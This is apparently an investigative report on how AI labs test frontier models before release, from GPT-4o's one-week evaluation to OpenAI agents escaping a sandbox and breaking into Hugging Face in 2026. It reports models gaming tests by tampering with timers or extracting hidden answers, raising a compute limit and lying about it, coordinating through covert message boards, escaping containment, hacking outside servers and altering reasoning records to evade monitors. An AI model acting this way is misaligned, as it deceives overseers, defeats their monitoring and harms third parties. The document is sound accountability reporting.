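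Still, the testers had prepared. In the weeks before launch, they held dry runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready as soon as the model was, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. More than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem, also helped OpenAI. They came from 29 countries and tested successive versions of GPT-4o for several months before launch, according to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. This is compatible with the Post's report because the red teamers worked on unfinished versions, while the one-week limit applied to the formal tests for catastrophic risk.

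OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August, almost three months after the launch. The most serious complaints about the model since then have been about its effect on vulnerable users, which the testers were not checking for that week.

### Days to test o3

Short testing periods seem to have become more common at OpenAI by 2025. The evaluation group METR received an early version of GPT-4.5 only a week before the model's release that February, according to METR's summary. In April the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to test OpenAI's newest models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. One of them, who had worked on testing OpenAI's upcoming o3 model, said that the company had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less, and called the new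 approach "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster".

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* also sets out two more specific complaints from the witnesses. OpenAI had committed to testing whether someone could customise a model for misuse. Testers do this by training a copy further on specialised material, for example about dangerous viruses, and checking how much more it can do. The work takes expert help and specially made data, and the newspaper reported that OpenAI had done it only for older, weaker models. If so, OpenAI had skipped a test it had promised to run, which is more serious than rushing one.

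The other complaint was about checkpoints, the intermediate versions of a model saved during training. Labs can save time by testing a checkpoint while training continues, but the results may not apply to the version they release. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said automation had made the tests more efficient and the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

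OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, five days after the newspaper's report. OpenAI's system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini shows that some testers were less rushed. METR's work on earlier checkpoints took 15 days, and government institutes in Britain and the United States also had early access. METR described its o3 tests as short and said they used only simple tools for turning the model into an agent, according to All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*. METR did not mean that it had less time than it had for o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model.

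The outside testers found problems even in the time they had. METR caught o3 trying to cheat in about 1 percent of its task attempts. One task was to make a computer operation run faster, but in 5 of 24 attempts the model interfered with the scoring instead, for instance by replacing the timer so that it recorded an implausibly short time. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, gave a model 100 credits of computing power and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and later lied about it.

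OpenAI published these findings, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that o3 fell short of the "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities. METR also did not think its results indicated a significant risk of catastrophe, but it warned that testing a finished model can offer only limited assurance. On this evidence, OpenAI released o3 with known flaws that both its advisers and METR considered tolerable. On 24 April, eight days after launch, OpenAI added a section to the card on evaluating the model's reasoning. At least some of the reporting was therefore unfinished on release day, though those results may never have been a condition for release.

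### The update that flattered users

The day after OpenAI added that section, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. A week later, the company published a detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

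The problem began in training. OpenAI scores many of the model's responses using several "reward signals", which measure qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, engineers added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

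The weights given to the signals can matter more than the signals themselves. Suppose, with made-up scores, that an honest answer gets 8 points on the main signal and 5 from users' ratings, while a flattering answer gets 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 percent of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 5.8. If it counts for only 40 percent, the flattering answer wins by 7.4 to 6.2, even though nobody decided to reward flattery.

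OpenAI ran its usual checks before the launch, and the automatic tests generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and people seemed to like the update. But some expert testers, employees who talk to each new model at length, thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy.

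None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, but this update could harm users who had no bad intentions. OpenAI therefore had good test results to weigh against a vague unease. It launched the update because users liked the model, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This fast recovery gives some support to OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a mistake lasting a few days could reach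 a lot of people.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release. It committed to acting on testers' impressions even when the metrics looked good, and planned to let volunteers try some updates first. It admitted that it had announced the change poorly because it expected the effect to be subtle. OpenAI normally writes system cards for big launches, so someone who checked only those could have missed this update.

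By OpenAI's account, this looks more like negligence than recklessness, since nobody seems to have recognised the danger and gone ahead anyway. But the company's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time, so they had good reason to build a test for it earlier. A longer testing period would have helped only if somebody had used it to follow up on the testers' unease.

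### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Families have since asked courts to decide whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o properly. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and Altman. They allege that the company cut months of planned safety testing to one week so it could launch GPT-4o before a rival product from Google. According to Fortune (2025), the suit also alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Raine's conversations with ChatGPT had become, but did not end them. The family's lawyer said the case would examine whether OpenAI had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market".

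OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of the chats showed his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It also said he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The flattering update cannot have contributed to his death, because he died about two weeks before it was released.

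More suits followed, and in February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 of them, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The motion for coordination described eight of the cases, five of which are about the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

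The coordinated cases were still at an early stage in August 2026, when Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In April, a federal judge had refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. That ruling lets the case continue but doesn't establish that its allegations are true.

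In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) also count five new private complaints from that week in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states make a wide range of accusations, many of which resemble earlier claims against Meta over social media. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three suits that week, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

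The plaintiffs can cite the Post's report that OpenAI tested GPT-4o in a week, and an OpenAI representative confirmed that figure for the catastrophic-risk tests. They will find it harder to show that the short testing period caused the harm. Those tests covered dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and another month of them would probably have revealed little about how the model treats a distressed teenager over hundreds of conversations. OpenAI said in its account of the 2025 update that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the launch process. That is better evidence that OpenAI lacked an important test than that it rushed. If the cases reach trial, sworn testimony may show whether anyone proposed such a test in 2024 and what happened to the proposal.

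### Google, xAI and missing system cards

The main complaint against Google and xAI is about their safety documentation. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet, but did not publish a model card (its name for a system card). *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) points out that Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish safety reports for major new models, and had made similar promises through the G7 and at a summit in Seoul. A Google spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and would publish the documents later.

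The card appeared 22 days after the release, according to TIME. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". On 28 April Google added a mention of outside testers but did not name them, according to a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. A longer report followed in late June.

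In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". The company replied that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI", the British government's AI Security Institute, as Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. But TIME established that Google had not given the institute access before launch. The company's statement could still be accurate, because it didn't specify when the institute tested the model, but that timing is important for judging whether Google launched too soon.

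Bankston argued that companies unable to keep even these basic promises "are clearly releasing models too quickly". That goes a little too far. A late card shows that a company launched before finishing its paperwork, but Google may well have finished the tests. Still, a lab that has completed its tests already has most of what it needs for a six-page card, so a three-week delay means that Google, at the very least, gave the document a low priority.

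Companies also disagree with their critics about which releases need a safety report. Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" version and then as a "preview", and promised a fuller report with the final one. Nolan notes that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because, the company said, it was "not a frontier model". The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it. That is the sensible definition for safety, because labelling a model a "preview" doesn't stop people from misusing it.

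xAI, Musk's company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card at all. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless". Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, also criticised the missing documentation, according to Futurism. Both worked for competitors, and OpenAI had itself been late with system cards, but anyone could check what they said. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, as Nolan (2025) notes in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

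Soon after Grok 4's launch, users who asked for its surname found that it searched the internet and sometimes answered "MechaHitler", a name that an earlier version of Grok had given itself days before while praising Hitler. When users asked for its opinion on political subjects, it sometimes looked up what Musk thought. xAI said it had investigated immediately and changed the model's instructions. A few hours of ordinary conversation might have caught these faults before launch. They don't show whether xAI's tests for dangerous capabilities were any good, because a model can have faults like these and still be unable to help anyone build weapons.

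xAI published its first model card and a risk framework in August. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the framework would reduce risk very little and that xAI did not seem to be thinking seriously about catastrophe.

Much less is known about how long Meta and the Chinese labs test their models. Researchers criticised Meta's card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, for being about as brief as Google's. Barak named the Chinese company DeepSeek among the developers that usually publish such cards, which put it ahead of xAI on this point, but he added that the safeguards on DeepSeek's R1 model were easy to bypass with prompts. METR published its evaluation of R1 in March 2025, about six weeks after DeepSeek had posted the model's weights online, when the model could no longer be recalled.

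### GPT-5.6 Sol and the limits of testing time

In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not get a reliable result. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) put the horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and at more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a margin of error of 13 to 11,400 hours.

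OpenAI had given METR a good deal of access, including to a version of the model without the usual safeguards and to the model's unedited reasoning. METR concluded from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, but it did not consider any of its own measurements robust. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

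The following month, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause development. The break-in doesn't show that METR's judgement was wrong, because METR had mainly studied whether GPT-5.6 Sol could automate software work and AI research. But it shows that much can remain uncertain about a model after outsiders have tested it.

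| Model and release | Testing or documents | Who said so | Company's position | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Up to six months of testing | People involved, in Windows Central | Preparation reduced the risks without eliminating them | An early version in Bing had already threatened users |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week for catastrophic-risk tests | Three anonymous people and an OpenAI representative, in the Sun Journal | "Squeezed", but enough time | Lawsuits over harm to users |
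| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Model card after 22 days | TIME | Tests came before release, and Google kept its promises | Fuller report in June |
| o3, April 2025 | Days for some testers, 15 days for METR | Eight people, in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*; OpenAI for METR's time | Automation made tests more efficient | OpenAI added more results eight days later |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Usual checks, but none for flattery | OpenAI | Launching was "the wrong call" | Withdrawal began after four days |
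| Grok 4, July 2025 | No system card at launch | Nolan | An adviser said xAI had run tests | Offensive answers; first card in August |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | Outside test with no robust result | METR | OpenAI gave METR access and shared internal incidents | Took part in the Hugging Face break-in |

Counting days of testing is a crude way to compare these launches, and Heidecke's point about automation is fair. A team that can type 200 test questions a day needs 50 days to ask 10,000, while a program can ask them in an afternoon. The faster test is just as good if the questions are the same and the marking is as good.

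Automated tests can only check for problems that somebody has thought of. People testing GPT-4 took two months to find some of its dangerous capabilities, and the employees who sensed something odd about the update that made a model flatter users noticed it by talking to the model. Developers also need time after a test to understand the result, retrain the model and test it again. If the launch date is already fixed and they get a worrying result on the last day, they must delay, release something else or decide that the problem is tolerable.

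Even a long test is less informative when the model suspects it is being tested, since it may behave better than it would in normal use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment and worried that later models might become better at hiding bad behaviour. It concluded that ruling this out would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which a normal pre-launch test doesn't provide.

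### Models in use inside the lab

A lab can also take serious risks with a model it hasn't released. At a briefing in Washington on 29 September 2026, Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, told reporters that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Chan thought this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents but did not say which. He also suspected that the evaluations published before release don't reflect how the labs have been using the models.

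The companies have confirmed part of this. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said in July that when its Claude models hacked three companies during testing, they were running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions. These admissions concern particular tests, so they don't show how often labs run models without protection during everyday work.

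Testers have a good reason to switch off some safeguards during a test. If a model refuses every request to attack a computer, they learn that the refusals work but not what an attacker could do after getting past them. OpenAI has described giving outside testers versions with and without safeguards for this reason. But a lab can remove a model's refusals and still monitor it. Monitoring and a secure test environment are more important in such a test, because the model will no longer refuse harmful requests.

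Monitoring may not be enough either. Gioino reports that OpenAI's systems failed to flag what its agents were doing during the Hugging Face break-in. Chan's colleague Sam Manning said the agents had tried to hide what they had done by altering the record of their reasoning. Investigators used AI tools to go through those records, and Chan considered the tools "super, super unreliable".

OpenAI built new monitoring safeguards for one model only after the model had pursued unauthorised actions while staff were using it. The company has since described replaying a small set of those situations with the safeguards in place. It found that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model had connected to computers its owner was using and tried to get into others belonging to different employees,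 without a good reason.

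## What did OpenAI do with the warnings it had before the Hugging Face break-in?

OpenAI staff saw signs of the behaviour behind the break-in more than six weeks before it happened. They found more signs in late June and early July, but the tests either carried on or restarted within days. The evidence for these signs comes mainly from OpenAI's own account. The New York Times, citing leaked emails and anonymous employees, reported that two employees had also told executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its tests properly.

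Hugging Face runs a platform that hosts more than a million AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software, partly to decide which safeguards the models needed. It ran the tests in a "sandbox", an isolated set of computers that was supposed to keep the models off the internet. According to the Californian broadcaster KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the sandbox.

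### From late May to 7 July

During training runs in May, some of OpenAI's agents (models set up to carry out tasks on their own) began leaving notes for one another on a shared server, using it as an improvised message board. Some also accessed the internet when they were not supposed to. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI did not identify the team in the report or explain how the team interpreted what it saw.

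The Next Web's article *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were getting out. A safer claim is that one team knew, since nothing in OpenAI's account shows that the news reached senior managers.

On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. The staff who responded traced it to agents in one of the hacking tests and found that the agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

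The decision may have seemed reasonable that day, because staff who run a hacking test expect activity that looks like hacking, and they may have handled many similar alerts that month. But they had investigated the alert and found agents sharing information when they were supposed to be working separately. Even if this had done no damage yet, it showed that the isolation was failing.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use knocked out the shared server. While restoring it the next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control over it. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and reported the flaw to the software's developer. OpenAI restarted the hacking tests on 7 July.

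OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board, although other staff had come across it at least twice. Without that information, they could easily have mistaken the incident for an ordinary break-in to one server and assumed that repairing the server would be enough.

But part of the problem was in the models, and repairing a server could not fix that. The agents that set up a new message board on 8 July had trained while the first one was running, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating in such ways. The May warning was therefore probably the most valuable, because OpenAI still had time to stop the models from learning the habit. Stopping a single test on 27 June might only have delayed the trouble, unless someone had also asked where the agents had learned it.

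### The break-in and its discovery

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. The unreleased model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help.

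Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI got in touch the next day "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer" to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not yet know that its models were responsible.

On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its systems, which agents had already penetrated deeply. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that these matched its own findings. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

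OpenAI therefore only discovered that its own models were responsible because agents had also attacked OpenAI. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, thinks OpenAI might otherwise never have noticed. That seems too pessimistic, because Hugging Face had already found the name of one of OpenAI's servers while investigating and could probably have traced the attack. But OpenAI would then have learned from the victim what its models had done.

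### What OpenAI has conceded

On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In the report it conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary it wrote that they "should have", a difference Mowshowitz pointed out. By writing "should have", OpenAI came close to admitting negligence, rather than only that it had an opportunity to respond earlier. Outside lawyers helped with OpenAI's response, so the milder wording may have been deliberate, but then it is odd that the company published the stronger wording on the same day.

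OpenAI did not admit to recklessness in either version, because it never conceded that anyone had recognised a serious risk and accepted it. It attributed the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible test questions and very persistent models. Mowshowitz replies that any large set of test questions will contain some impossible ones, and that developers make models persistent on purpose.

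Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, also doubts that this was such a surprise. She called it an "open secret" among AI developers that they had long expected an incident like this and still didn't know how to prevent one. If she is right, OpenAI can hardly call the danger unimaginable. But a developer can expect a model to escape one day without realising that a particular model is about to do so.

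OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The company used it on many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. This matches what four people familiar with OpenAI's training told Reuters, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. They said that models under evaluation run on a separate system without monitoring by default, and that the tests produce so much data that staff sometimes struggle to keep up.

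OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident to catch the kinds of behaviour involved. But even the older software would have given OpenAI a chance of an earlier warning, which it did not have.

OpenAI also now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June the on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, although their own investigation had shown that the alarm was real. The new rule would have required them to stop the test if the system had rated the alert as severe. OpenAI has promised clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve a restart, which suggests that the old rules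 were unclear.

### The emails to executives

On 29 September The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints the opening of the article.

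The reporters saw messages in which the employees raised this concern, so there is good evidence that the employees gave the warning. The reporters may also have seen the executives' reply, since they describe "exchanges" between the two sides, but they paraphrase it and do not clearly state how they know of it. The claim that OpenAI then added no security measures relies on the accounts of the employees, who were not authorised to speak publicly. The broader claim that OpenAI often neglected security comes from employees and independent security researchers.

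The Times wrote that the executives "ignored" the warning, but by its own account they turned it down, replying that the schedule came first. This is worse for the executives, because their reply shows they at least understood that there was a complaint. If they hadn't replied, they might not have read it.

Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and acts immediately when outside researchers report a flaw. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its development and recognised that it needed to improve faster. His reply is taken from 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the Times article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. It is a general defence of OpenAI's practices and does not explain why the executives rejected this particular request.

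OpenAI's technical report supports the employees' central point, since the company had not turned on its monitoring for the tests that went wrong. How much the executives knew depends on how specific the emails were. If the employees warned that a model might get out and attack someone while nobody was watching, the executives had notice of almost exactly what happened. But the executives could have agreed to a request for better records of the tests without seeing any serious danger in waiting.

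The deadline doesn't fully explain the break-in either. OpenAI describes the model that did most of the damage as a research prototype that it never intended to release. Pressure to launch other models on time could explain why the company monitored its testing poorly in general, but not why this test couldn't have waited a few weeks while staff found out what had happened in June.

Yang adds that employees said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. That doesn't show which executives answered the emails.

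Other people have described a similar attitude to security. The researchers who spoke to the Times said they had found flaws that exposed employees' internal messages and could have exposed source code and users' chats, and that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had raised concerns about security practices before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). These accounts make it more believable that security had a low priority at OpenAI, but they mostly concern protection against intruders rather than containment of a model.

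### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the idea of "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped from a joint in one of the booster rockets because cold had stiffened the rubber rings that sealed it.

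Engineers had first found damage to one of these rings after a flight in 1981. The design allowed for no damage, so they treated this as a warning and studied it. They concluded that the ring had a margin of safety and that a second ring would hold if the first failed, and they formally accepted the risk. The next flights came back safely. When worse damage appeared, the engineers repeated this process, and their earlier decisions made the new damage look less alarming. In 1985 NASA placed a formal restriction on launches because of the problem, then waived it for each flight that followed, including Challenger's last.

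The evening before that launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Some of the engineers later said they had felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe.

Vaughan concluded that managers had largely followed the safety rules, and that years of small decisions had changed their idea of an acceptable risk. She had begun her research suspecting that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. She also found that warnings were weakened or lost as they moved through the organisation, which she called "structural secrecy". NASA's most senior officials did not hear about the argument with Thiokol before the launch.

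In Vaughan's account, the process starts when something departs from what the design allows. That clearly happened at OpenAI, where agents reached the internet despite the company's restrictions. People then examine the problem and decide to accept it. The decision of 27 June seems to fit this step, although OpenAI has not published its reasons. The May observation is harder to classify, because outsiders don't know whether the team examined what it had seen.

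After that, a run of good luck makes the decision look correct. This plausibly happened at OpenAI too. The Decoder reports that an anonymous employee mentioned earlier sandbox escapes to TIME and said that staff "always try to patch them". Staff who have seen several harmless escapes may not be very alarmed by another, even while they try to patch the holes. Thiokol was also working on a better joint while the shuttles kept flying.

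The comparison with NASA gets weaker after June. The same groups of NASA engineers and managers reviewed the damage repeatedly over more than four years, whereas less than seven weeks passed between the first known observation at OpenAI and the break-in. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July incident had apparently never heard of the message board, so they couldn't have become used to the problem. Structural secrecy describes their situation better, because the warning existed but had not reached them.

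The emails fit Vaughan's account least well. The managers in her book believed that the launch was safe. If OpenAI executives knew that the tests were poorly monitored and went ahead to meet a release date, they deliberately traded safety for speed, which Vaughan concluded that NASA's managers had not done. They may instead have believed that the sandbox was strong enough that they did not yet need better monitoring. In that case they were more like NASA's managers, and their mistake was one of judgement.

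### Rival explanations

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, thinks OpenAI was reckless. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, published the same day as the Times article, Marcus (2026) described the incident as "Greedy company makes bad choice that causes chaos". He wants OpenAI to replace its management, and expects anyone who sues over the incident to use the emails as their first exhibit and win large punitive damages. He compares the case to that of the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end collisions. Ford lost a famous lawsuit over the car.

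The emails are the best evidence for this view, because they could show that executives knew of the problem and put the schedule first. But Marcus had no evidence beyond the Times article, and he inferred the greed himself. A court would also want to know how serious a danger the executives had been told about, and what else they knew about the safeguards.

Mowshowitz is most critical of OpenAI's handling of the message board, which he calls "a complete and utter failure of security and security culture". He thinks staff judged the agents' behaviour by the harm it had caused so far, when they should have asked what it revealed about the models. He also complains that OpenAI explained its decisions far less thoroughly than its technical failures, and included nothing about what its employees were thinking. That last complaint is fair, because the technical report gives the timing of agents'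 steps to the minute but doesn't explain why a person decided on 27 June to let the test continue.

Other commentators see the break-in mainly as a failure of ordinary computer security. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, says the problem lay more in the surrounding computer systems than in the models' alignment, meaning their goals. *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* blames OpenAI for its lack of protections and Hugging Face for a vulnerable database. OpenAI replies that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents found flaws nobody knew about. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

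Better security would probably have prevented this break-in, and a well-designed system should be able to survive unknown flaws, which are a normal hazard. But weak security is an incomplete explanation. In early July, OpenAI did roughly what a conventional security team does, which is to repair the hole and restart the system, and agents found another way out within a day.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objects to the popular story that OpenAI's models went "rogue". She accuses the company of "sidelining very basic engineering practices and accountability" in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She thinks talk of machines with their own intentions helps OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products seem extremely powerful. The legal scholar Klonick (2026) similarly warns in *The AI That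 Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the incident could lead regulators to the wrong remedies.

Khlaaf is right that the word "rogue" hides the human decisions. People chose to run the tests without the monitoring software, to let one continue in June and to restart them in July. But she goes too far in denying the models any autonomy, because nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and they took many steps over several days to do it. OpenAI is still responsible for its decisions, and the models' autonomy arguably makes those decisions more important, because a company has more reason to watch a system that may act unpredictably.

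These explanations are partly compatible. The sandbox had flaws, the models had learned bad habits, and staff who saw warning signs did not tell the people who needed to know. On the public evidence, the failures in May, June and early July look more like negligence than recklessness. The executives' reply to the emails is the part of the story most likely to support a charge of recklessness.

### Official investigations

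Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and hired outside forensic specialists, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In late August the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, as part of an investigation into the incident. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reported on 26 August that attorneys general from other states had asked the company to preserve internal documents. The subpoena and these requests came before the Times revealed the emails.

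Outsiders have already seen some of OpenAI's internal records, but they were studying other questions. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a separate report on the models' behaviour. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI's lawyers with the technical investigation. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its own staff responded to the early signs. It has since fired members of its safety team who were involved in investigating the break-in, and the dispute over their dismissal continued in October (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

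State investigators could try to obtain the full emails, the executives' replies and the records of the on-call decision. With those, they could find out when the two employees wrote, what danger they described, and whether anyone who read their warning also knew what the team had seen in May.

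## When have developers delayed or withheld a model, and why?

Frontier labs have held back several models they could legally have released, sometimes before anyone was harmed. These decisions are the best evidence against the claim that labs are reckless. But most of the delays lasted only weeks or months, and OpenAI paused its training in 2026 only after models had escaped their test environments. Nearly all the well-documented cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

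### Early cases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay would not have stopped a determined spammer, because in August two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, posted their own copy of the full model, built with about $50,000 worth of computing.

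Google demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 and kept it from the general public for almost two years, apart from a restricted trial. Managers worried about false and offensive answers and about the company's image. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that Google had more "reputational risk" than a start-up. Google's caution protected its own users, but by then two of the engineers behind LaMDA had left and founded Character.AI, which opened a similar chatbot to the public in 2022. Families later sued that company over harm to teenagers.

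Anthropic had a working version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, as the company later explained in *Core Views on AI Safety*. OpenAI then launched ChatGPT, which had about 100 million users within two months. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This is the clearest early case of a developer withholding a model, because nothing had gone wrong yet and Anthropic had no other product to sell.

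In June 2023, Meta published its research on Voicebox, a speech generator that could imitate a voice from a two-second sample, but kept the model private because of the risk of misuse.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

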